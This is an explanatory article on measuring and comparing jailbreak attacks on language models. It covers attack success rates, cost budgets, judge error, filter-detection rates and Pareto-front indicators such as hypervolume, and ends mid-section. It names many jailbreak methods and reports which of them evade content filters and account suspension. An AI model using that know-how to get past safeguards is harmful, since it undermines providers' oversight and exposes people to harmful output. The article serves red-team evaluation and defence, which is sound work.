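# How to summarise red-team results when attack strength, stealth and cost trade off

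## What does a single attack success rate leave out?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails before a hostile party does. AI developers adopted it from defence and computer security. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now regularly use it to evaluate models, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also cites the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, as signs of government adoption.

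The target is usually a large language model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. Filters may also scan its inputs and outputs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a red team as people whom a developer pays, or otherwise motivates, to show safely that they can get past such safeguards. The team applies an attack to each harmful request on a list, for instance by disguising the request so that the model complies (a "jailbreak"). A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether the response is harmful.

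The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, researchers first used ASR to measure how often small changes to inputs fooled neural networks, and jailbreak researchers later adopted it as their main metric. The suite pairs the rate with a baseline, the share of harmful responses when the requests are sent unaltered. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a large comparison of jailbreaks in which this baseline ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model. They read the requests and found that many would not break the providers' rules on any reasonable reading.

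People use ASR to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a new safeguard worked, or that one attack method beats its rivals. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that ASR can support most of these claims, and they draw a comparison with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but whether the new treatment is superior also depends on its side effects, its price and who can get it, which survival rates don't measure. Similarly, a 65% ASR against a rival's 40% isn't enough to show that a jailbreak is superior.

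A single attack success rate can hide how many tries the attack made. One published study compared two attack methods and reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. For each request, Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses from the model and put forward the most promising one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient spent 500 steps refining its prompt but drew only one response. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on any one try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Much of the gap between the two methods could therefore come from the number of responses drawn.

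Repeated attempts cost money and attract attention. An attack budget is the most an attacker can use per request, in model calls, computation, money or hours. A red team can express the risk of discovery as a detection rate, the share of attack attempts that the defender's filters or reviewers flag. Budget and detection are linked. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated hostile queries to a commercial model run into rate limits and abuse detection, and can end in a suspended account. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework of 37 attack methods, analyses attacks for efficiency and stealth as well as success.

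Defenders also need to know how much effort an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues want to know whether safeguards make misuse laborious enough to deter people, so their proposed evaluation mainly produces a curve relating hours spent evading safeguards to harmful requests fulfilled. They compare that effort with an estimate of how long a would-be attacker would persist. If the system would have closed a red-teamer's account, the red-teamer carries on working, but the evaluators add time to that person's score. A success rate alone can hide a large increase in the effort required. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested. Yet AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also records a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two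 models released six months apart.

A single ASR also leaves out how much an attack method's results vary with its settings, and most of what follows depends on this variation. An attack method is a named procedure for producing attacks. It usually has several settings, such as the number of attempts or the template it starts from, and each setting gives its own result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one method at 36 settings against the model Mistral-7B. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, and the average was about 16%. Different settings also succeeded on different requests, and together the 36 settings succeeded on all 100. Reporting only the 81% would accurately describe one setting but would be a poor guide to the method as a whole.

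### Two methods, four results

In an invented example, a red team tries two attack methods against the same system, each at two settings. The attacker picks one setting and uses it on every request.

| Method and setting | ASR | Cost per request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Method A, cheap | 30% | $10 |
| Method A, expensive | 90% | $80 |
| Method B, cheap | 50% | $35 |
| Method B, expensive | 70% | $40 |

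If the red team reports each method's best success rate, method A beats method B by 90% to 70%. But an attacker with a budget of $50 per request can't afford A's expensive setting, so B wins by 70% to 30% on the same runs with the same judge.

The leading method changes twice as the budget grows. Only Method A is affordable from $10 up to $35, Method B leads from $35 up to $80, and Method A leads again from $80 onwards. He and colleagues found similar changes in rank among real attack methods when they gave each method the same number of calls to the target.

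Other summaries don't settle which method is better. Averaged over their two settings, both methods succeed 60% of the time, but B has the lower average cost, $37.50 against $45. Dividing cost by success rate gives the average spending per harmful response obtained. By that measure, A's cheap setting is best, at about $33, while B's best setting comes to about $57. This measure suits an attacker who wants harmful responses in bulk and doesn't mind which requests fail, but it doesn't help one who has $50 to get an answer to one particular request.

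Reporting each method's best success rate and lowest cost separately can mislead, because the two figures may come from different settings. Method A would be listed at 90% and $10 and Method B at 70% and $35, which makes A look better on both, but A has no setting that achieves 90% for $10. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, found this kind of reporting in a number of the 95 software engineering studies they reviewed. They consider it suitable for someone who wants an extreme result but not for someone who wants a balanced one. They criticise averages more strongly, constructing a case in which one set of results contains an option better than everything in the other set but still has the worse average on both objectives.

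### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some attacks can be compared without setting a budget or deciding how much money a higher success rate is worth. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An attack that succeeds on 70% of requests for $35 dominates one that succeeds on 70% for $40 and one that succeeds on 50% for $35. An attacker who cares only about success and cost has no reason to choose a dominated attack.

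Neither method in the example dominates the other. Method A's cheap setting costs less than both of B's settings but succeeds less often, while A's expensive setting succeeds more often than both but costs more. Within each method, the more expensive setting also succeeds more often, so no setting in the table dominates another.

The Pareto front of a set of results, or front for short, consists of the results that no other result in the set dominates. Method A's front and Method B's front have two points each, and all four points are on the front when the results are pooled. In a study of real attacks, He and colleagues use the same idea. For methods that use a second language model to write the prompts, they count calls to the target and calls to the helper model as separate costs, and ask which methods reach a given success rate without another method beating them on both. No method was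 best on both costs at every success rate they examined.

Dominance also applies to whole fronts. One front is better than another if, for every point on the second, the first has a point that equals or dominates it, and the reverse does not hold. *Quality Assessment of Pareto Set Approximations* (Zitzler, Knowles and Thiele, 2008) lists four possible outcomes: the first front is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The fronts of Methods A and B are incomparable. If Method A had a third setting with 70% success at $35, that setting would dominate both of B's, and A's front would be better for every attacker at every budget.

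An ordering like this is a partial order, which means it can rank some pairs of attacks and leave others unranked. Adding objectives can leave more pairs unranked. If one attack dominates another on success and cost but filters flag it more often, the two become incomparable once detection is included. Two attacks that are already incomparable on success and cost stay incomparable whatever their detection rates.

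So any score that ranks one method above the other must depend on a judgement about which trade-offs matter, as well as on the four results. Suppose the defender believes that every attacker can afford either $50 or $100 per request. An attacker with $50 gets 30% from Method A and 70% from Method B. An attacker with $100 gets 90% and 70%. If half of the attackers have the larger budget, A's average success is 60% and B's is 70%, so B is the greater threat. If three quarters do, A's average is 75% and A is the greater threat. The two methods tie when exactly two thirds have the larger budget. The defender can't work out from the red team's table whether the real share is above or below that. Clymer and colleagues need a similar distribution, of how much time attackers will spend, and they use it in a risk model that takes the surveyed judgements of threat experts as one of its inputs.

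### From a front to a number

A quality indicator is a rule that turns a whole front into one number. People want such numbers even when one front dominates another, because dominance doesn't show by how much. Zitzler, Knowles and Thiele draw one front that dominates a second narrowly and another by a wide margin. Hypervolume, a common indicator, is 277 against 231 for the close pair and 277 against 76 for the other. It also ranks a third pair, at 277 against 174, that dominance cannot rank.

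Three indicators matter most for what follows:

- Hypervolume is the area, or with three or more objectives the volume, between a front and a chosen worst-case corner called the reference point.
- The epsilon indicator is the smallest uniform improvement one front needs before it matches or beats every point of another.
- Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance to a front from each point of a reference set, which stands in for the unknown best possible front.

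*Quality evaluation of solution sets in multiobjective optimisation* (2019), a survey, catalogues 100 quality indicators. That number is less surprising given that each indicator has to supply a preference that dominance lacks, and many preferences are possible. Zitzler, Knowles and Thiele want the preference stated openly. For example, they write that a claim that one method outperforms another on hypervolume should include the assumption that hypervolume reflects what the decision maker wants.

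Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues showed in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (2003) that indicators which score each front separately cannot, in general, reveal whether one front is better than another in the dominance sense, even when finitely many are combined. At best, a higher score shows that a front is not worse than the other, but the two may still be incomparable. Indicators that take both fronts as input can avoid this limit. Anyone who has the original points should check dominance directly before computing any indicator.

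These tools come from research on optimisation algorithms. An engineer designing a computer system may want it to be fast and cheap, and an algorithm that searches for good designs will return a set of compromises to choose from. To compare two algorithms, researchers have to compare the sets they return. For years they mostly compared plots by eye, and they developed the indicators to be more exact. Machine learning researchers now use the same indicators when they tune models for several goals at once. Hypervolume is the most popular, according to *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), because it requires no prior knowledge of the best possible front.

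In that setting, a better front is good for everyone involved because it gives the engineer better designs to pick from. When the points are attacks, a better front is bad for the defender because it means attackers can have more success for less money or with less risk of discovery. It is still a success for the red team, which the defender hired to find strong attacks. The engineer picks a design to suit a budget they know, but the adversary picks the attack, so the defender has to guess at the adversary's budget and appetite for risk.

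## How are attack strength, stealth and cost measured?

### Strength

An attack success rate counts each response as either a success or a failure, but most judges start from a graded score and apply a cut-off. In OpenRT, a framework by Wang and colleagues, the judge scores responses from 1 (firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and users can set the cut-off anywhere on that scale. Wang and colleagues counted only a 5 as success in their own experiments, so a response scoring 4, which contains clearly violating content but doesn't comply fully, counted the same as a refusal.

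Changing the cut-off score above which a response counts as a success can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on the model Qwen2.5-32B, with 512 responses per request. Their judge, StrongREJECT, scores each response from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was. At a cut-off of 0.5, best-of-N sampling, which tries random variations of a request until one works, succeeded on 100% of requests and Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 95%. At 0.8, best-of-N fell to 45% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient to 68%.

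Averaging the graded scores avoids the need for a cut-off, but it can also change how attacks rank. He et al. reported both success rates and average scores for attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their own attack, ReCode, succeeded on 46% of requests, while TAP, which uses a second language model to search a tree of candidate prompts, succeeded on 43%. Yet TAP had the higher average harmfulness score, 0.58 against 0.46. An average also gives two half-useful answers the same score as one complete answer and one refusal, even though only the complete answer helps an attacker who needs full instructions. Success rates at two or three cut-offs would better distinguish these cases.

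Researchers also disagree about what a judge should look for. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes definitions of success that range from any failure to refuse, even if the answer is useless, to an answer correct and complete enough for someone to act on. A developer checking whether a model follows its policy needs the lenient definition, while one estimating real harm needs something closer to the strict one.

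Wu and colleagues built a judge that applies the strict definition. It splits a response into steps, checks each step by web search, checks that the steps are in a workable order and then scores how usable the whole response is. They ran it on samples of responses that four earlier benchmarks had labelled successful. On three of the four, it rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled responses.

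They also collected 154 responses from models that had chosen to give a wrong answer instead of refusing. Five other judging methods counted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks, with StrongREJECT the most lenient. The new judge still counted 42%. Wu and colleagues didn't confirm that every answer was wrong, so these are not exact error rates, but they suggest that judges often count fluent but wrong answers as successes.

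### Judge error

Limbach and colleagues checked their judge, StrongREJECT, against human labels. One author labelled responses that the judge had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The largest reported gap was for an existing attack, Inpainting, on a model protected by a defence called Circuit Breakers. The attack success rate (ASR) was 36.7% by the judge's scores and 11.7% by the human labels. The paper's statement that automated judges can overstate ASR by up to 213% comes from this gap.

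That figure comes from one person's judgement of 65 responses in a single case, so it isn't a typical error rate. The labeller saw only responses that the judge had called harmful, so the study couldn't find harmful responses that the judge had missed. But an error this large would be enough to reorder many published comparisons.

Judge error also favours attacks that make many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless responses harmful, and an attack counts as successful if the judge calls any of its responses harmful. An attack that never obtains anything harmful would score 1% with one try. If the errors are independent, it would score 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%, with 128 tries, and over 99% with 512. Real errors probably cluster on particular requests, which would slow the growth, but attacks that make many tries would still benefit most.

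*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter rule. It draws five responses to each attack prompt and counts the prompt as successful only if the judge calls all five harmful. This makes a stray false positive matter much less, but it also changes what is measured. A prompt that works 80% of the time would pass this test only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), but would almost always pass a test that required one success in five.

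An attack trained on a judge's scores can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Limbach and colleagues' attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains a model to write prompts that earn high StrongREJECT scores. On requests not used in training, IHO beat Inpainting against Circuit Breakers by 72% to 25% under StrongREJECT, but only by 60% to 50% under a different judge. IHO stayed ahead after a correction based on the human labels, so some of the improvement was real. Still, the final measurement of such an attack should use a different judge from the one used in training.

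### Stealth

The most direct way to measure stealth is to send attacks through the filter that will protect the system and count how many it flags. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, He and colleagues could do this because the interface they used reported when a content filter had stopped a call. The filter stopped 40.4% of ReCode's calls. When they removed the part of ReCode that makes requests look like code, that share fell to 15.1% and the success rate rose from 46% to 57%, so the change improved both stealth and strength.

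A per-call flag rate can make an attack look stealthier than it is. The less conspicuous version of ReCode made about 12 calls per request. If each call independently had a 15.1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag per request would be 1 − 0.849¹², or about 86%. The per-request rate would matter more to an attacker whose account is suspended after one flag.

Outside researchers also can't count flags that a provider does not disclose. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red-teaming. A measure that scores each prompt separately would not predict a suspension based on an account's pattern of use.

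When a filter blocks every response it flags, flagged attempts fail, so the success rate already includes the filter's effect. When Limbach and colleagues put such a filter around Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of best-of-N sampling fell from 50% to 10%. Penalising best-of-N again for those flags would count the filter twice. A separate detection rate is more useful when a flag has consequences after the attacker has received the response, such as a human review of the account.

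#### What perplexity misses

Many researchers use perplexity as a substitute for testing a filter. A language model reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

If the model gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity, so a filter can catch attacks made of scrambled characters by blocking prompts whose perplexity is above some limit.

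Wang and colleagues measured stealth this way, using the model Qwen3-32B. They called attacks that scored below 10 highly stealthy and those above 30 conspicuous. FlipAttack, which scrambles the characters of a request, scored 412, and CodeAttack, which presents requests as code, scored 5.4.

But perplexity measures how unlikely the text is, and a harmful request in plain English can be very likely text. A filter that checks meaning may still catch it. He and colleagues' results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 are consistent with this, since prompts styled as code drew more flags. They used a different model and different prompts from Wang and colleagues, so their results don't directly test CodeAttack's score, but they do show why low perplexity shouldn't be taken to mean a low detection rate.

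Perplexity also doesn't measure repetition. A filter could learn to recognise a fluent template after a few uses, and a provider could notice an account that sends hundreds of fluent variations. Harmless prompts can have high perplexity because they contain typing errors, unusual names or a language the scoring model handles poorly, so a stricter limit that catches more attacks may also block more ordinary users.

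Human reviewers may notice things that filters and perplexity scores miss. Hu and colleagues come closest to measuring this with a score they call fidelity. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on real user prompts, then divided its perplexity on real prompts by its perplexity on generated ones. The score is higher when the attacks look more like ordinary use. But a prompt can resemble ordinary use in style and still have content that would alarm a reviewer. A direct test would mix attacks into ordinary traffic, ask reviewers to find them, and record both detections and false alarms.

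#### Successes without a flag

Stealth scores can also differ because they use different denominators. Conditional stealth is the share of successful attacks that escape a flag, while the joint rate is the share of all requests that end in an unflagged success. Suppose a quiet attack succeeds on 20% of requests and filters miss 90% of those successes, while a loud attack succeeds on 80% of requests and filters miss 40% of those successes. The quiet attack has higher conditional stealth, but the loud attack has a higher joint rate (0.80 × 0.40 = 32%, compared with 0.20 × 0.90 = 18%).

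The better measure depends on what a flag does to the attacker. If flags have no lasting effect, the loud attack gets more unflagged harmful responses from the same list of requests. Suppose instead that the provider closes an account after its first flagged success and, for simplicity, never flags failures. The quiet attack has nine unflagged successes for every flagged one, so it averages nine before losing the account. The loud attack averages two thirds of an unflagged success. An attacker who can't easily replace the account should therefore prefer the quiet attack.

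Conditional stealth is still a poor headline figure, because an attack that succeeds once in a thousand requests and goes undetected that time scores 100%. Neither conditional stealth nor the joint rate can be calculated from separately published success and detection rates. If an attack succeeds on half of its attempts and filters flag half, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on whether the flags fall on the successes or the failures. A red team therefore needs to record whether each attempt succeeded and whether it was flagged.

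### Cost

An attack's cost can include calls to the target, calls to a second model that helps write the prompts, tokens, computation, money and human hours. These measures often rank attacks differently. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, 2026) compared GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON on 18 requests against Llama 3.1 8B. Both attacks repeatedly alter prompts and keep the ones that work.

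| Measure | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests with a success | 15 | 4 |
| Calls to the target | 9,000 | 6,600 |
| Calls to helper models | 1,709 | 16,858 |
| Tokens used by helper models | 988,160 | 3,788,181 |
| Bill for helper models | $0.47 | $2.70 |
| Running time | 3 h 9 min | 5 h 47 min |

PAPILLON needs fewer target calls but has higher costs on every other measure in the table. Eighteen requests are too few to settle which attack is better, but they are enough to show that the comparison depends on the cost measure. The dollar figures exclude the target's computation because the researchers ran it on their own hardware. They also exclude the time people spent writing the 25 templates that GPTFuzzer started from.

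Counting tokens can rank attacks differently from counting calls, because some calls are much longer than others. Wang and colleagues define efficiency as average resource use per attack, in tokens, calls or time. Against GPT-5.2, an attack called Crescendo used 6.1 million tokens in 1,161 calls, while AutoDAN used 5.1 million in 9,406. Crescendo would therefore rank better under a limit on calls, but it would cost more if the attacker paid by the token. Because the average includes failed attacks, a method that gives up early can look efficient even if it rarely succeeds, so the average has to be read alongside the success rate.

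Human labour is the hardest cost to assign to a single request. Limbach and colleagues treat it separately from computation and include both writing prompts and the engineering needed to set up an attack. Suppose someone spends ten hours on a template and values their time at $50 an hour. Spread over ten requests, the template costs $50 per request, but over a thousand requests it costs 50 cents. Any figure for cost per request therefore depends on an assumption about how often the attacker will reuse the work.

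#### Should computation be the common unit?

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring an attack's total computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The total includes the operations used by the target, any attacker model, the judge and any gradient calculations. The paper estimates that a model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so an 8-billion-parameter model processing 250 tokens would use about 4 trillion.

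Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for measuring an attack's effort in FLOPs, drawing on computer security, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it. Query counts can hide differences in effort, because one step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient evaluates 128 candidate changes to a prompt, while one step of a template attack just fills in a template. FLOPs put both on the same scale and, unlike running time, don't depend on the hardware. They can also be converted into energy, time or money, the paper adds, by a factor that depends on the machine or the contract. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attacks on the same model could differ more than tenfold in the FLOPs needed to reach 50% success.

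He et al. object that the attacker's own compute and calls to the target model aren't interchangeable. An attacker can run a helper model all night on their own computer, but a provider may limit or suspend their account after a few dozen suspicious calls. Two attacks with equal FLOPs can therefore expose the attacker to very different risks. Outsiders also can't calculate the FLOPs used by a commercial model whose size is secret, but they can count calls to it exactly.

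The best unit depends on the target. FLOPs make sense when the attacker runs the target on their own hardware, because no provider limits their calls. For a commercial service, He and colleagues have the stronger case. Converting FLOPs to money is also less reliable for such a service, because it preserves rankings only if every part of the attack has the same price per operation. An attacker who runs a helper model at home and pays a provider for the target pays very different prices per operation for the two.

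### Attacks under equal call budgets

*Fair ASR*, an August 2026 study by He and colleagues, shows how much a shared budget can change results. It tested 11 attack methods: three sets of handwritten templates, best-of-N sampling, and seven methods that use an attacker model to write or improve prompts. Each method could make up to 100 calls to the target per request and stopped at its first success. Refusals, blocked responses and warm-up calls counted towards the limit. The study reports a curve of success against number of calls for every method except the templates, which run out after a handful of tries.

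On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led best-of-N sampling by 60.5% to 43.5% with five calls, but best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% with 100. Other methods also changed rank with the number of calls. Averaging results over five target models, He and colleagues ranked the eight methods that don't rely on fixed templates. PAIR, whose attacker model revises a prompt after seeing the target's response, came last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100.

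TAP's early lead over best-of-N is more secure than best-of-N's late lead over TAP. Out of 200 requests, TAP led by 34 early on and best-of-N led by nine later. He et al. repeatedly resampled the requests and found that the broad pattern held, but resampling can't reveal judge error. They used Llama Guard 4 as the judge, and Limbach et al. found that it gave high harmfulness scores to gibberish from the Circuit Breakers model. A few false positives over many tries could account for part of best-of-N's nine-request lead.

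ReNeLLM looked best when measured by target calls, succeeding on 98.7% of requests on average with only 3.9 target calls per request. But target calls leave out much of its work, because it may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it. To reach 60% success on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call and an average of 17.5 attacker-model calls per request, while PAIR needed 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker-model calls. ReNeLLM's count also excludes calls to a separate model that checks its rewritten prompts.

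The size of this trade-off depends on the test. With a different attacker model, a different list of requests and the larger Llama 3.1 70B as the target, ReNeLLM and PAIR both needed about 3.8 attacker-model calls to reach 60%, so PAIR's advantage in attacker-model calls had almost disappeared. ReNeLLM still needed only one target call, compared with PAIR's seven.

A new method can also beat an old one on both costs, or on cost and success together. He and colleagues designed ReCode after seeing these results. With at most 20 target calls, ReCode averaged 81% success and 7.0 attacker-model calls across five models, while ReNeLLM averaged 57% and 18.7. A better attack can therefore replace points on the Pareto front that had looked like unavoidable trade-offs.

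Eight simple CodeAttack templates averaged 90.7% success, more than most of the automated methods achieved with 100 calls. He et al. acknowledge that their budget excludes token use, prices and the labour of writing templates.

### Diversity, coverage and fidelity

A criminal may need only one prompt that works, but a red team often wants many different ones, because a developer needs varied examples of failure to fix a model. Wang and colleagues measure this diversity by converting each successful prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distance between every pair. An attack called Mousetrap scored only 0.17 for diversity but succeeded on 97.5% of requests against GPT-5.2. It would worry a defender more than its diversity score suggests, but it gives a developer relatively little variety to train on.

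Hu and colleagues define coverage and diversity alongside fidelity. Coverage is the share of 14 categories of harmful content in which more than 10% of generated prompts succeed, after near-duplicates are removed. Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts in each category. They used one language model to attack Llama 3.1 8B, first without extra training and then after training the attacking model towards different goals.

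| Version of the attack model | Coverage | ASR | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No extra training | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 92.9% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 85.9% | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone more than doubled the success rate but reduced diversity and fidelity. Training for all three goals beat the untrained model on every measure in the table. But none of the four trained versions dominates another, so choosing between them means deciding how much success to give up for diversity or fidelity. Hu and colleagues suggest coverage for discovering risks, diversity for safety training and fidelity for estimating how often a product will fail in normal use.

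The table has no column for the cost of training, so it doesn't show that the version trained for all three goals is better value. Coverage depends on the 10% cut-off. A category with a 9% success rate counts as uncovered, and one with 11% counts the same as one with 90%.

### Which measures deserve an axis?

Using every available measure can produce a front with eight or nine objectives, where hardly any attack dominates another. A measure deserves an axis if it varies between attacks or settings and the person the results are for would accept a worse score on another measure to improve it. If a measure affects the results but nobody would trade anything for it, the red team should hold it constant and report its value.

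The judge, its cut-off, the list of requests and the version of the target count as conditions under this test. A more lenient judge, for example, raises the success rate without giving an attacker anything useful. Changing the attacker model can also change the success rate. When He and colleagues replaced one attacker model with another of similar size, AutoDAN's average success rose from 28% to 49%. A red team can use the same attacker model throughout, or treat each one as a separate setting and include its price in the cost.

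The number of calls to the target model should be an axis if it can vary between attackers. If the provider stops everyone after 20 calls, that limit is a fixed condition of the test. Calls to the attacker model can be combined with tokens and computation into a single cost in money when the attacker can buy more of each. Target calls should stay separate if the provider's limits prevent the attacker from buying more.

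The actual filter's detection rate is a better measure of stealth than perplexity, unless the filter itself relies on perplexity. Stealth doesn't need its own axis if the filter blocks everything it flags and a flag has no further consequences, because the attack success rate (ASR) already counts blocked attempts as failures. Diversity should have its own axis when a developer is choosing attacks for safety training, but usually not when a defender is estimating what a single attacker could achieve.

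In the example of Methods A and B, the two axes are success and dollars per request, and all four settings use the same judge, requests and target. If the defender also reviews flagged accounts after responding, the red team would need to measure detection at each setting as a third coordinate.

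## What does hypervolume reward?

Hypervolume uses boxes that each stretch from a result on the front to the reference point, the worst-case corner. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines the score as the size of the region these boxes cover together, counting any overlap only once.

For success and cost, suppose that setting i succeeds on a share sᵢ of requests and costs cᵢ per request. Put the reference point at a cost limit C and 0% success. The hypervolume is then the area of the union of the rectangles

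[cᵢ, C] × [0, sᵢ].

Each rectangle contains every combination of cost and success that setting i equals or dominates, up to the cost limit.

### Calculating it for Methods A and B

We put the corner at $100 and 0% success. Method A's cheap setting succeeds on 30% of requests for $10, so its rectangle is 90 wide and 30 high, with an area of 2,700. Its expensive setting succeeds on 90% for $80, so that rectangle's area is 20 × 90 = 1,800. The two overlap in an area of 20 × 30 = 600. Method B's rectangles have areas of 65 × 50 = 3,250 and 60 × 70 = 4,200, with an overlap of 60 × 50 = 3,000.

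- Method A: 2,700 + 1,800 − 600 = 3,900
- Method B: 3,250 + 4,200 − 3,000 = 4,450

Method B therefore has the higher hypervolume. Subtracting overlaps works for two settings, but the number of terms roughly doubles with each extra setting. The 36 settings that Maple and colleagues ran would need about 69 billion terms. It is much quicker to sort the settings by cost and cut the area into vertical strips, one for each range of budgets.

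| Budget per request | Best success with A | Best success with B |
|---|---:|---:|
| $0 to $10 | 0% | 0% |
| $10 to $35 | 30% | 0% |
| $35 to $40 | 30% | 50% |
| $40 to $80 | 30% | 70% |
| $80 to $100 | 90% | 70% |

Multiplying each width by its height and adding up the strips gives 3,900 and 4,450 again.

### An attacker with a random budget

Hypervolume is also proportional to an attacker's average success rate across budgets. Let S(b) be the best success rate an attacker can get with a budget of b, or zero if they can't afford any setting. The area under the front is the integral of S(b) from $0 to C, so dividing it by C gives the average success rate when every budget in that range is equally likely. With a $100 limit, this average is 39.0% for Method A and 44.5% for Method B.

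Reading hypervolume as an average success rate answers a complaint by Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, that a dominated volume doesn't by itself show how good a set of results is. The average is easy to understand, but it is only as realistic as the assumed budgets. Here, the assumption is that as many attackers have $80 to $100 to spend as have $0 to $20.

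If instead half of all attackers have budgets spread evenly below $25 and the other half evenly from $25 to $100, Method A's average becomes 32.0% and Method B's 29.7%, so A is now the greater threat. These averages are weighted hypervolumes, in which some parts of the area count more than others. A defender with any evidence about attackers' budgets should use it to set the weights.

Weighting dollars equally also affects which improvements raise the score most. Halving the price of Method A's cheap setting, from $10 to $5, adds 150 to the hypervolume, while cutting the expensive setting from $80 to $70 adds 600. Someone who cares about proportional savings would probably consider the first change the bigger improvement, and would need a logarithmic cost scale to reflect that.

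### Adding detection as a third objective

If the red team also measures detection, each rectangle becomes a box and the hypervolume becomes a volume. Suppose filters flag 10% of attempts with Method A's cheap setting, 60% with its expensive setting and 50% with either of Method B's. With the corner at $100, 0% success and 100% detection, Method A's boxes fill 24.3% and 7.2% of the whole space. They share 2.4% of the space, so together they fill 29.1%. Method B's total is about 22.3%, so Method A now has the larger hypervolume.

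The random-budget reading still works if the attacker also has a random limit on detection rate and rejects any setting above it. Method A's 29.1% is that attacker's average success rate. The calculation treats the budget and the detection limit as independent, although well-funded attackers might be more cautious. It also gives an attacker who would accept a 95% detection rate the same weight as one who would accept only 5%.

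Each box in this volume multiplies the success rate by the rate of escaping flags, and the product can differ from the rate of undetected success. Method B's expensive setting succeeds on 70% of requests and escapes flags on 50% of attempts, so its box uses 35%. With one attempt per request, the real share of unflagged successes could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. If a flag makes a success worthless to the attacker, the red team should plot unflagged successes against cost. That leaves only two objectives and makes the score easy to explain.

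### Strict Pareto compliance

The main theoretical argument for hypervolume is that it is strictly Pareto-compliant, meaning that if one front is better than another in the dominance sense, the better front always scores higher. The better front dominates everything the other front dominates. It also has at least one point that the other front doesn't equal or dominate, which adds extra area.

Unlike hypervolume, an average can fall when a method's front improves. If Method A gained a setting that succeeded on 40% of requests for $15, its front would improve because attackers would have a useful extra option. Its hypervolume would rise by 650, but its average success over all settings would fall from 60% to 53%.

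The guarantee holds only if both fronts use the same reference point and every result is better than that point on every objective. Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, note that a result beyond the reference point adds nothing to the hypervolume. If Method A gained a setting with 99% success at $120, its front would be better but its hypervolume would stay at 3,900. A setting that cost exactly $100 would also add nothing, because its rectangle would have no width. Hupkens, Emmerich and Deutz (2014), in *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, therefore require a reference point that every measured point dominates, and ideally every point on the true front too. Moving the reference point outwards to meet this requirement can change the ranking of incomparable fronts.

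For a weighted hypervolume to be strictly compliant, the weight must also be positive almost everywhere inside the corner, according to *Preference-Shaped Expected Hypervolume and R2 Improvement* (Emmerich, 2026). If a defender gave no weight to budgets between $35 and $40, for example, Method B's cheap setting would add nothing to the method's score.

#### Other indicators with the same property

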